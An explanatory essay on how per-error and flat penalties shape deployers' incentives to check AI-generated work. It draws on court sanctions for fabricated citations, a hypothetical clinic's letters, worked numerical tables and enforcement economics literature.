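# Per-error and flat penalties: how each shapes the incentive to check AI output

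## What is being penalised, and why would a deployer check AI output at all?

Organisations that use AI-written work are responsible for the mistakes in it. A court or regulator may impose a penalty for each error, or one fixed penalty however many errors there are. American courts have done both to lawyers whose briefs cited cases that an AI system had made up. In Oregon, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, set penalties of $500 for every made-up citation and $1,000 for every invented quotation or misstatement of the law. In New York, the federal judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on two lawyers and their firm. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, that case involved six nonexistent opinions.

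Six more invented cases would have added $3,000 to the penalty in Oregon. The New York court set no amount per case, and its $5,000 penalty also covered the lawyers' later false statements to the court. The difference between the two rules matters most before filing, when someone in the office decides how long to spend checking.

### From draft to discovered error

A clinic might use an AI system to write letters to its patients about test results, doses and appointments. The company that builds and supplies the system is the *developer*. The clinic, which uses the system and sends the letters, is the *deployer*. Before a letter is sent, the clinic's staff may carry out *verification*, or checking, which is costly effort to find and correct errors. An error that checking misses and that reaches the outside world is an *escaped error*. It becomes a *discovered error* only if a patient, regulator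 or court finds it and can prove it. The chance of that is the *discovery probability*, *q*. If *q* is 0.2, one escaped error in five is discovered on average.

Much the same happened in the New York case. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts that one lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it for flow and grammar, without opening any of the cited cases. The filing went in on 1 March 2023 with the errors still in it. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases.

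Castel also listed the harms such a filing causes. The opponent spends time and money exposing it, the court loses time it could have spent on other cases, and the client may lose arguments that rested on real precedent. Judges find their names on opinions they never wrote. The person who skipped the checking bears little of this harm, at least until they are fined. The order fined the lawyers and their firm, but not OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

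### Why a deployer checks too little

Checking takes the deployer's time, while much of the benefit goes to other people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models deployers who each bear only a fraction of the social cost of their failures. Whenever that fraction is below one, deployers check less than would be best for society, and checking approaches zero as the fraction does. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar problem inside an organisation, where a worker weighs a personal loss from failure against the effort of checking. Such a worker may check less than the employer would want, even without being biased or mistaken. Both results are theoretical, but they assume little more than that people weigh their own losses and effort.

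Some numbers from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, show how large the effect can be. Suppose that an error in a draft takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and that an escaped error costs 600 minutes to put right later. In Lijo's model, checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds

time to find ÷ (cost of an escaped error − time to repair) = 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

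Suppose the deployer loses only 60 minutes to each escaped error, a tenth of the total, and other people lose the rest. The same formula then gives a threshold of 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. The deployer would not check a tool that gets one letter in twenty wrong, although checking is well worth the time when everybody's losses are counted. A penalty on the deployer equivalent to the other 540 minutes per escaped error, on average, would bring the threshold back to 0.85%.

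Most escaped errors never lead to a penalty, so a deployer weighs the *expected penalty*, which is the size of the penalty times the probability of having to pay it. A $500 charge with a discovery probability of 0.2 gives an expected penalty of $100 per escaped error. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, built a general theory on this idea, in which offenders compare expected gains and losses as anyone else does. For someone indifferent to risk, a fine ten times as large at a tenth of the probability deters equally well. Becker added that catching offenders costs money, so the best attainable number of offences is usually above zero.

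The theory applies to neglect as well as crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that the offender's gain may be the money saved by leaving out a precaution, which describes the unread letter fairly exactly. They also give the standard correction for undetected errors, which is to divide the harm by the probability of detection, *q*. The factor 1/*q* is called the *multiplier*. If *q* is 0.2, the multiplier is five, so an error that does $100 of harm calls for a penalty of $500.

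Penalties give a deployer no reason to check for errors if they expect none. Schwartz testified that he was not looking for a fabricated case because "I just never thought it could be made up." He took the error rate to be zero, so his expected fine was also zero, however large the fine for an error might be.

### Three penalties and three bills

Three kinds of penalty need exact definitions.

- A *per-error penalty*, written *f*, is a sum that the deployer pays for every discovered error. With *D* discovered errors the bill is *f* × *D*.
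- A *flat penalty*, written *F*, is one fixed sum that the deployer pays once if at least one error comes to light, whatever the number. The bill is *F* when *D* is one or more, and zero otherwise.
- A *conduct-based fine* is a fine for checking too little. It is due whether or not an error occurred.

Polinsky and Shavell make a related distinction between strict sanctions, which apply whenever a party has caused harm, and fault-based sanctions, which apply only if the party also fell short of a standard. Unlike a fault-based sanction, a conduct-based fine can be imposed without harm, but only if an inspector can establish how much checking took place.

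Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 letters a month and 40 of the drafts contain one error each. Staff who read a letter against the patient's record catch three errors in four, and patients or the regulator discover one in five of the errors in the letters sent. The per-error penalty is $500 and the flat penalty is $5,000. The conduct-based fine is $3,000 for any month when staff leave some letters unread.

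| Letters that staff read | Escaped errors | Discovered errors | Per-error bill | Flat bill | Conduct-based bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Half | 25 | 5 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| None | 40 | 8 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

The error counts are averages and would vary from month to month. In a month when no errors were discovered, the per-error and flat penalties would both be zero, but a clinic that had left letters unread would still owe the $3,000.

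In the flat column, the clinic pays the same whether it reads everything or nothing. Its behaviour depends on the *marginal incentive*, the penalty it saves by preventing one more error. Under the per-error rule, preventing one more escaped error saves $100 in expectation, whether forty remain or ten. Under the flat rule, a clinic with forty escaped errors saves less than a dollar by preventing one, because one of the others will almost certainly trigger the $5,000 penalty anyway. The saving is larger when few errors remain, because preventing one may then avert the whole penalty.

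Actual laws are more complicated than these pure forms. Many include a *cap*, an upper limit on the total penalty, and where the law sets none, the payer's wealth acts as one. Some have a *cut-off*, an error rate or standard of care at which the penalty jumps. Every rule needs a *unit of violation*, the thing that counts as one breach, which may be an error, a document, a person, a day or a system. The Oregon court counted citations and statements. If a regulator treated the clinic's AI system as the unit, it would find one breach in the table above where another regulator found eight, and a penalty "per violation" would then work exactly like a flat one.

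### Why AI makes the choice matter

A clinic with typists faces the same problem in principle, but AI changes the quantities, starting with the time it takes to produce a draft. Lijo reworked figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes. If a person reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times faster than before, however good the drafts are, and nearly all the remaining time is spent on human reading. Newer models do not remove that limit unless they also make review quicker. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that evaluation can take just as long when the output turns out to be sound, and that more capable models may help with checking but also produce more material to check.

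A higher volume of output makes checking harder. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), the number of items times the minutes each one needs must fit within the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, reviewers skip or skim items, and the number of undetected errors grows with the volume. Naito is concerned with institutions that anyone can submit to. The Japan Patent Office, for instance, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the figure for the month before, and the trade press connected the surge with AI drafting. A clinic can choose how many letters it sends, but each additional letter takes almost no effort to write and several minutes to read.

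A single error is often small. A patient given the wrong appointment time wastes a trip, and few patients would take that to a lawyer. Forty such errors a month may add up to real harm without anyone wanting to sue. Catalini and colleagues expect spending on verification to collapse in these conditions, where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak.

How much a person must read also depends on the tool. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) ran six kinds of document work from financial services through four AI models and scored 5,093 pieces of output. It estimated what share of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. For a plain tool the share was 100%, because about 96% of the output was correct but it gave a reviewer no sign of where the other 4% might be. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each answer, the share fell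 to 49%, and the errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups on cases held back for testing. Having the tool also check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but that version took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain one and stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups.

These figures probably make the tools look better than they are. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, and when the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. Even on the better figure, a clinic with 1,000 letters would have to read about 490 of them. A penalty therefore has to get deployers to spend a good deal of human time on checking, though it may also lead them to choose tools whose errors are easier to find.

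### Errors that no reading of the output reveals

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, distinguishes two kinds of error. *Errors of commission* are present in the output, such as a fabricated citation, a misquoted source or a misstated ruling, and a reader can check each against the record. *Errors of omission* are things that should be in the output but are missing, such as a binding precedent or a material fact. Nothing in the text points to the gap, and Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

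Rules on checking mostly address errors in the text rather than omissions from it. The Oregon courts have issued a notice telling anyone who drafts a filing with generative AI to verify that the cases exist, that the quotations appear in them, and that the paraphrases are objectively reasonable. A lawyer could do all of that and still miss the controlling decision. Williams reports that a New York judge has named the neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

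In the clinic's letters, a wrong dose is an error of commission, and leaving out an abnormal test result is an error of omission. To catch the omission, someone has to read the patient's file and work out what the letter should have said, which takes most of the time the AI was meant to save. Omissions are also less likely to be discovered later, because a patient who never heard about a test result has no reason to ask about it, whereas a patient given the wrong appointment date turns up on the wrong day and complains.

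Nobody knows how wide this gap is in practice. Williams found that existing studies of legal AI count failures at particular moments but do not measure how detectable they are. But if omissions take more work to find and seldom come to light, a clinic fined $500 per discovered error will probably spend its checking hours on dates and doses rather than on looking for omissions. A fine for leaving letters unread would not correct that if staff only had to read the letter itself, because they could read every one and still miss the result that the system left out.

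## How much checking does each kind of penalty buy?

Reading more letters lowered the clinic's per-error bill but left its flat bill unchanged. A little algebra shows when this happens and how large the effect is.

### What it is worth to prevent one more error

Suppose a deployer sends out *n* outputs, and a share *r* of them contain an escaped error. Each escaped error comes to light with probability *q*, independently of the others. The expected number of discovered errors is then *nqr*, and the expected per-error bill is

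*nqr* × *f*.

Under the flat rule, the deployer pays nothing only if no error at all comes to light. A single output causes no trouble with probability 1 − *qr*, so all *n* of them cause none with probability (1 − *qr*)ⁿ. The expected flat bill is

*F* × [1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ], or roughly *F* × [1 − exp(−*nqr*)],

where exp(−*x*) means the constant 2.718… raised to the power −*x*.

The marginal incentive comes from differentiating each bill with respect to *r*. The slope of the per-error bill is *nqf*. The slope of the flat bill is *nqF*(1 − *qr*)ⁿ⁻¹, or about *nqF* × exp(−*nqr*). One escaped error more or less changes *r* by 1/*n*, so preventing one error saves the deployer

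- *qf* under the per-error rule, and
- about *qF* × exp(−*nqr*) under the flat rule.

Only the saving under a flat penalty depends on how many errors remain, through the factor exp(−*nqr*), which is roughly the chance that none of the other errors is discovered. This factor is 0.90 if the deployer expects 0.1 discovered errors, 0.37 if it expects one, 0.007 if it expects five, and about two billionths if it expects twenty.

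When *nqr* is far below 1, the two rules have nearly the same effect. If a sole practitioner sends out 50 documents a year, 2% of them contain an error, and each error has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected number of discovered errors is 0.1 a year. A flat penalty of $1,000 would cost the practitioner about $95 a year on average, and a per-error penalty of $1,000 would cost $100. The difference is small because two discoveries in one year are very unlikely.

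Economists who study pollution fines draw the same distinction. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of that literature, explains that the level of a penalty affects whether a firm exceeds an emission limit, but once the firm has decided to exceed it, only the additional penalty for additional pollution affects by how much. Heyes compares this to fixed costs, which influence whether a company enters a market but not how much it produces there. A fixed fine can work well for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to install a filter, but checking AI output is mostly a decision about how much to check.

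### Ten thousand outputs

An invented example shows how much the amount of checking can differ under the two rules. A deployer produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong before any checking. Each error that escapes checking does $100 of harm to other people and has a 10% chance of being discovered. Each round of checking costs $4,000, or 40 cents per output, and removes half of the remaining errors.

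| Rounds of checking | Escaped errors | Cost of checking | Harm | Checking plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 100 | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| 2 | 50 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| 3 | 25 | $12,000 | $2,500 | $14,500 |
| 4 | 12.5 | $16,000 | $1,250 | $17,250 |

Two rounds are best, because at $4,000 a round and $100 an error, a round is worth doing only if it catches more than 40 errors, and the third catches 25. Mathematicians have studied proofreading as a problem with the same structure, where each reading costs money and so does each missed misprint. *Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) showed that if the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the best plan is to fix the number of readings in advance. It is therefore reasonable to treat the number of rounds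 as a single decision.

Now suppose the penalty is $1,000 for each discovered error, which is the $100 of harm times a multiplier of ten. The expected penalty per escaped error is then $100, so the deployer's total expected penalty equals the harm in every row of the table. The last column then shows the deployer's own costs, and it chooses two rounds. Any penalty between $800 and $1,600 per discovered error would lead to the same choice.

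The next table gives the deployer's total cost, checking plus expected penalty, under three flat penalties. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100, and the cheapest option in each column is in bold.

| Rounds | Expected discovered errors | Chance of at least one | Total cost, *F* = $30,000 | Total cost, *F* = $33,000 | Total cost, *F* = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | almost 100% | **$30,000** | $33,000 | $100,000 |
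| 1 | 10 | almost 100% | $34,000 | $37,000 | $104,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | $37,800 | $40,800 | $107,300 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 91.8% | $39,500 | $42,300 | $103,800 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 71.4% | $37,400 | $39,500 | $87,400 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 46.5% | $33,900 | $35,300 | $66,500 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 26.8% | $32,100 | $32,900 | $50,800 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 14.5% | $32,300 | **$32,800** | $42,500 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 7.5% | $34,300 | $34,500 | **$39,500** |

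If a flat penalty is below about $32,700, the deployer does no checking. Just above that figure it jumps to seven rounds, so no flat penalty leads it to choose two. At $100,000 it does eight.

### Why the deployer jumps

Under the flat $33,000 penalty, the first round of checking costs the deployer $4,000 and cuts the expected number of discovered errors from twenty to ten. With ten still expected, a penalty is practically certain, so the round lowers the expected penalty by only about $1.50. The second round lowers it by about $220 and the third by about $2,500. After three rounds, the deployer has spent $12,000 to lower its expected penalty by about $2,700.

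After that, each error matters more. The fourth round saves about $6,700, the fifth $8,200, the sixth $6,500 and the seventh $4,100, each more than the $4,000 a round costs. The eighth would save only $2,300. Over seven rounds the deployer spends $28,000 and saves about $28,200, a slight gain. If it stopped after any of the first six rounds, it would have done better either to skip checking or to continue.

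By the same reasoning, a deployer would never choose exactly two rounds, whatever the size of the flat penalty. Two rounds cost the deployer less than none only if the penalty exceeds about $1.2 million. But a third round saves more than it costs once the penalty passes about $53,000, so a deployer facing $1.2 million would go well beyond two.

Seven rounds of checking leave one or two escaped errors, but the deployer spends $28,000 to prevent less than $20,000 of harm. Including the harm from escaped errors, the total cost is about $28,200 with seven rounds and $20,000 with no checking. In this example, a flat penalty large enough to change the deployer's behaviour is worse overall than no penalty.

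A flat penalty can do better if a single error is not enough to trigger it. *Designing Service Level Contracts for Supply Chain Coordination* (Sieke, Seifert and Thonemann, 2012) analyses contracts in which a supplier pays a fixed sum whenever it fills less than an agreed share of a manufacturer's orders. It proves that, for any agreed share, some fixed sum leads the supplier to hold the amount of stock that is best for the two companies together. In the example above, a $20,000 penalty due only when eight or more errors came to light would lead the deployer to do exactly two rounds of checking. But the regulator would have to set that threshold to fit this deployer's volume and discovery probability, whereas a per-error penalty does not have to be adjusted for volume. *Designing service level agreements for inventory management* (Liang, 2013) recommends penalties proportional to the shortfall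 over lump sums where possible, mainly because they leave a supplier less room to game the contract.

Some field evidence comes from pollution control in China, where inspectors used to impose a single fine for a violation, however long it lasted. A factory that had just paid therefore gained little by cleaning up. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge* (Hu, Wang and Wu, 2024) studies a change that Chongqing introduced in 2007 and Shenzhen in 2010. Inspectors in the two cities returned after the first fine, and if the violation had continued, they multiplied the fine by the number of days between the visits. Before the change, Chongqing's factories corrected 4.8% of violations after a first fine. That share rose to 69% in 2010 and 95.5% by the end of 2014.

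Other things changed over those years, and the promise of a second visit raised the chance of detection as well as the fine for each further day. But Hu and colleagues also compared firms inside and outside the pilot cities. Firms that faced the daily charge because inspectors had caught them cut their emissions, while firms in the same cities that still faced only a one-time fine did not. Large firms invested in pollution control, but small ones produced less, and firms with plants elsewhere moved production there.

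### Why a flat penalty hardly touches a large deployer

The flat penalty fails in the example because the deployer is large enough to expect twenty discovered errors. If *n* changes and everything else stays in proportion, with checking still at 40 cents per output, a $1,000 per-error penalty leads the deployer to run two rounds of checking at every size. The effect of a flat penalty depends on the deployer's size.

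| Outputs | Expected discovered errors, no checking | Flat penalty at which checking begins | Rounds it then buys | Flat penalties that buy two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | $460 | 1 | $860 to $1,660 |
| 1,000 | 2 | $1,700 | 2 | $1,700 to $2,320 |
| 10,000 | 20 | $32,700 | 7 | none |
| 100,000 | 200 | $485,000 | 11 | none |

The flat penalties that lead the deployer with 100 outputs to do two rounds of checking are close to the per-error range of $800 to $1,600, as the algebra predicts. No single flat penalty suits all four deployers. At $1,000, the smallest deployer does two rounds and the others do none. At $33,000, the smallest does seven rounds to guard against harm that would average $200 without any checking, while the largest still does none.

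A $33,000 fine comes to $3.30 per output for a deployer with 10,000 outputs, and about three cents per output for one with a million. A large deployer also needs a lower error rate before it can expect to avoid the fine, because it must have almost no discovered errors in total. With 100,000 outputs, the eleven rounds in the table leave about one escaped error.

The period or batch that a flat penalty covers therefore matters as much as its size. If the law divided the 10,000 outputs into 100 batches of 100 and imposed a separate $1,000 penalty for each batch with a discovered error, the deployer would do two rounds of checking.

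Officials who set fines case by case could offset the dilution by charging large firms more. The US Federal Trade Commission had the power to do this around 1980, when the law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and counted each day as a separate violation. Altrogge and Shughart (1983), in *The Regressive Nature of Civil Penalties*, examined 57 of the agency's consumer protection cases from 1979 to 1981. Other things being equal, a firm with 1% more sales paid a penalty only 0.23% larger, so a firm with ten times the sales would pay about 1.7 times as much. Among firms that had violated an existing order against them, the increase was 0.41%, so a firm with ten times the sales would pay about 2.6 times as much.

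Sales are a rough stand-in for the number of violations, and the sample contains only firms that the agency penalised, so it can't show whether large firms face a higher chance of being investigated. But staff judgments that consumers had suffered a large injury made no measurable difference to the penalty either. A per-violation rule can evidently work more like a flat one when officials have discretion over the total.

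### How much depends on the assumptions

The example's least realistic assumption is probably that every round removes half of the remaining errors. Some errors are easier to see than others, and checkers catch the easy ones first. Tierney (1983) showed in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* that if detection rates vary from error to error, a model that uses one average rate always underestimates the errors left after repeated readings. In one of Tierney's cases, with an average detection rate of 90%, four readings left 22 times as many errors as the single-rate model predicted.

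Suppose that half of the 200 errors are obvious, and each round has a 90% chance of catching each one, while the other half are subtle, with a 10% chance. The first round still removes 100 errors, but the second removes only 18. Under the $1,000 per-error penalty, the deployer now does one round. This is also best for society, since one round costs $14,000 including harm and two cost $16,200. A flat penalty would have to reach about $180,000 before the deployer did any checking, and the deployer would then do 34 rounds. Under the per-error penalty, the amount of checking adjusts to how hard the errors are to find, even though the regulator may not know this. The flat penalty leads to a result further from the best one than before.

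The expected total penalty under the per-error rule is *nqrf* even if errors come in clusters, because expected values add up whether or not the errors are related. The flat formula assumes that errors are independent, but AI errors often share a cause. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) separates errors peculiar to one system from those common to systems built on the same underlying model, which a checking tool built on that model tends to miss. Clustering makes it more likely that no errors come to light, so a large deployer with clustered errors may gain more from checking under a flat rule than the table suggests.

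The calculations also assume that the deployer is risk-neutral. Under the per-error penalty, a risk-averse deployer might pay for a third round of checking to make its bill more predictable, so a smaller penalty could be enough. Garvie and Keeler (1994), writing on pollution enforcement, cite a 1979 result by Polinsky and an argument by George Stigler that also favour limiting fines: the largest possible fine may not be best when offenders dislike risk, and fines should rise with the severity of the offence so that offenders still have a reason to avoid worse ones. Under the flat rule, risk aversion can have the opposite effect. A large deployer that does no checking is almost certain to pay the penalty, while one that does seven rounds pays $28,000 and still has a one-in-seven chance of paying the penalty as well. A risk-averse deployer may prefer the near-certain fine, so it would take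 a penalty of more than $32,700 to get it to start checking.

Discovery probability, *q*, is the hardest of these quantities to know, and it affects the incentive differently under the two rules. Under a per-error penalty, the incentive rises in proportion to *q*. A deployer that believes *q* is 5% when it is 10% does one round of checking instead of two. Under a flat penalty, the marginal incentive *qF* × exp(−*nqr*) rises with *q* only while the expected number of discovered errors is below one. Above that, a higher *q* weakens the incentive, because the other errors become more likely to trigger the penalty anyway. If *q* doubles to 20% in the 10,000-output example, the flat penalty at which checking begins rises from $32,700 to about $37,400. A $35,000 penalty that led to seven rounds of checking at the original *q* would then lead to none.

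This could become a practical problem as errors get easier to prove. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for AI errors, treats the basic chance of proving an error once it has occurred as a feature of the AI rather than of the law. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and the companies that supply and use them to keep those logs for at least six months. Such logs give claimants evidence they previously lacked. They would strengthen a per-error penalty, but under a flat penalty they might only make a large deployer's fine more certain.

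The probability and size of a penalty may affect behaviour differently, even where theory predicts that only their product matters. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of fines for polluters, found that raising either one could be counterproductive where enforcement was weak. Where enforcement was strong, raising either one deterred pollution, but raising the probability had the larger effect. Doubling a per-error penalty may therefore not make up for halving the chance that an error is discovered.

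### When doing the work by hand is also an option

Besides choosing how often to check, the deployer could stop using AI for the task. Whether that makes sense depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. Ahuja argues that a tool is worth using even with full review when checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as when someone extracts figures from a form. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take nearly as long as deciding, so the tool may save nothing.

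In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker also chooses the probability that the AI does a single task and how much effort to spend checking the result. The worker gains *b* if the task succeeds and loses ℓ if it fails. More checking catches more errors, at a diminishing rate, and the worker redoes the task by hand after catching one. The loss ℓ acts as an expected per-error penalty. A flat penalty would work the same way here, because a single task can produce at most one error.

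Even so, the worker's behaviour can change abruptly. For any given level of checking, the worker's expected gain is a straight-line function of the share of work given to the AI, so it is highest when the worker hands over either nothing or everything. Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice is always to do the work by hand, use the AI and check its output, or use the AI without checking.

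In the paper's main numerical example, a person succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 8 to the worker. Suppose a worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is not worth the effort, and working by hand takes effort equal to 2 on the same scale. Working by hand raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × (8 + ℓ), where ℓ is the loss from a failure. That is less than 2 when ℓ is below 12, so with a loss of 11 the worker passes on everything the AI produces, unread. With a loss of 13, the same worker stops using the AI, and no loss in between leads to checking.

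A jump towards more checking can also lower quality. Suppose manual work takes 1 unit of effort and the worker slowly gets better at spotting errors. At some point the worker switches straight from manual work to using AI with about three-quarters of the maximum checking effort. That catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the overall success rate falls from 75% to about 74%. The worker saves some effort, but the employer, which has more at stake in each task, is slightly worse off.

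The boundary between unchecked and checked use of AI is usually smoother. Under the model's standard assumptions, checking effort rises gradually from zero as the incentive to check grows. It jumps only if a little checking catches almost nothing, or if getting started takes effort. Both seem plausible for a clinic's letters, where a quick skim reveals few wrong doses and a proper check begins with opening the patient's file. The switch between manual work and AI also becomes gradual if relying on AI has drawbacks that grow with use, because some workers then hand over only part of the work. In the model, when time is short, workers who are poor at checking and can no longer do the task themselves turn to unchecked AI.

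Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. On the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, whereas each round in the 10,000-output example removes half. The 9% figure can't be treated as typical, because it comes from one person and a strict definition of success, and the exercise was meant to show how to apply the model rather than to test it. But if real checking is often that weak, a per-error penalty may change which tasks people give to AI more than how carefully they read the results.

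A sudden switch need not mean the penalty has failed. In the model, AI lowers quality only when the worker's gains, losses and costs differ from the institution's. If they match, the worker switches where the institution would want. A per-error penalty equal in expectation to the harm likewise aligns a deployer's losses with everyone else's. The jump from zero to seven rounds under a flat penalty has no such justification, because it comes from the shape of the penalty rather than the harm the errors cause.

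## How large should a per-error penalty be?

The $1,000 penalty in the 10,000-output example is the $100 of harm divided by the 10% chance of discovery. To see why that division works, let *E* be the number of errors that escape when the deployer spends *C* on checking, and let *h* be the harm each one does to other people. The best amount of checking for everyone together minimises

*C* + *hE*.

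The deployer pays for the checking and expects to pay *qf* for each escaped error, so it minimises

*C* + *qfE*.

The two sums are the same when *qf* = *h*, which gives

*f* = *h*/*q*.

The regulator does not need to know what checking costs or how well it works. The deployer knows this better, and at this penalty its own cheapest choice is also the best one overall. Any compensation the deployer already pays counts towards the total. If the total for a discovered error should be $1,000 and a court makes the deployer pay the victim $100, the fine should be $900.

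Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the multiplier through Becker back to Bentham, who set it out in 1802, and to an early version in Beccaria's work of the 1760s. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied it to the sums American courts sometimes order defendants to pay beyond compensation. They argued that courts should ordinarily award these sums if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law puts more weight on how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Calandrillo (2010) also thinks this is a mistake, and that a defendant who has escaped liability before should pay extra even if its behaviour was not egregious. AI errors support that view. A wrong appointment time is not egregious, but if only one in ten such errors is discovered, the penalty still has to be ten times the harm.

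The regulator also spends money processing each error it discovers. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, found that the best fine rises to reflect enforcement costs that grow with the number of offenders, but that fixed costs do not directly affect it. If each discovered error takes $150 of staff time, the penalty in the example becomes $1,150.

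### When care changes the chance of discovery

Dividing by *q* assumes that *q* stays the same however carefully the deployer checks. Craswell's article is mainly about cases where *q* changes with the level of care. In its running example, a firm has a 1% chance of leaking toxic waste, and a precaution would reduce the damage from $6 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has a 25% chance of paying for a leak regardless of its precautions, it values this one at only $2,500, and multiplying damages by four corrects this.

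Now suppose the precaution also lowers the firm's chance of having to pay from 25% to 10%. Without any multiplier, its expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and that $10,000 drop is already the right incentive. A fixed multiplier of four would raise the incentive to $40,000, and firms would spend far too much on precautions.

One remedy is to calculate a separate multiplier for each defendant, so the careless firm pays four times the harm and the careful one ten times. This restores correct incentives, but the careful firm then pays $50 million for a leak while the careless one pays $24 million. Many people would find that unjust, and Craswell adds that it could mislead the public about which firm behaved worse. Legal systems rarely set multipliers this way.

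The other remedy is a smaller multiplier that applies to everybody. Craswell gives its size as

*H*′ ÷ (*H*′*P* + *HP*′),

where *H* is the expected harm and *P* the chance of punishment, both at the best level of care, and *H*′ and *P*′ are the rates at which they change with care. If *P* does not change, *P*′ is zero and the formula reduces to 1/*P*, the ordinary multiplier. If *P* falls as care increases, the multiplier is smaller, and it can even drop below one.

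The same thing can happen in the 10,000-output example. Suppose the regulator seldom investigates deployers with few errors, so that *q* is 10% for a deployer that does up to two rounds of checking and 2% for one that does more. With a $1,000 penalty, two rounds cost the deployer $13,000 including expected penalties, and three cost $12,500. The deployer therefore does three rounds, although two are best for society. Lowering the penalty to $850 for everyone would lead it to do two again.

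How much this matters for AI errors depends on how the errors are discovered. Craswell thinks that more care usually lowers the chance of punishment, because prosecutors pursue the worst offenders and courts give careful defendants the benefit of the doubt. The effect is especially strong under fault-based rules, where the court is judging care itself. But Craswell also notes that when a precaution reduces the number of accidents without changing how bad each one is, each victim is as likely to sue as before. Checking letters mostly works this way, because whether a patient with the wrong date complains doesn't depend on how many other letters were wrong. Where discovery depends on individual complaints and the penalty is due regardless of fault, one multiplier based on the average *q* is probably good enough. It will be too large where the regulator chooses its targets by error rate or excuses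 deployers who can show that they checked.

An average can also mislead when *q* differs for reasons outside the deployer's control. For example, opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases in a brief, but patients can't easily check a dose. If *q* were 50% for legal filings, an error that does $100 of harm should carry a $200 penalty rather than $1,000. Setting separate multipliers for different kinds of work would fix most of this problem.

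The volume of output can also affect the multiplier. Craswell gives the example of a haulage company with one leaking truck, which leads the authorities to inspect all its others. A regulator who finds one wrong dose may likewise search every letter that the same AI system wrote. If so, an escaped error is more likely to come to light at a large deployer than at a small one, and the large deployer's multiplier should be smaller.

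### One price for unequal errors

The analysis so far assumes that every error does the same harm. Stigler (1974) explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that when harms differ, a uniform penalty gives an offender no reason to choose the less harmful offense. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. To discourage the larger theft, the law has to punish it more severely, which economists call *marginal deterrence*.

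A deployer chooses which AI errors to look for, even though nobody chooses to make a grave error instead of a trivial one. Suppose 100 errors remain in a batch of letters. Ninety-nine do $10 of harm each and one, a wrong dose, does $10,000, so the average harm is about $110. If the probability of discovery is 10%, a regulator who bases every penalty on the average harm will charge $1,100 for each error discovered. The deployer then saves an expected $110 by preventing any one error, whether it is the wrong dose or a $10 error.

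Suppose each trivial error costs $50 to find, and the wrong dose costs $500 because someone has to go through the patient's file. The deployer will find all 99 trivial errors, spending $4,950 to prevent $990 of harm, and leave the wrong dose in. Checking and harm together come to $14,950, compared with $10,990 if there were no penalty and no checking. The best plan is to find only the wrong dose, which brings the total to $1,490.

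A uniform penalty per error can also distort the choice of AI system. A tool that makes 20 trivial errors and five grave ones would cost the deployer a quarter as much in penalties as the one above, while doing more than four times the harm. The deployer also gains nothing by making an error less damaging, for instance by printing a number that patients can call if a dose looks wrong. Craswell makes the general point that taking care lowers the chance of paying a fine, but lowers the amount only if the fine is proportional to harm.

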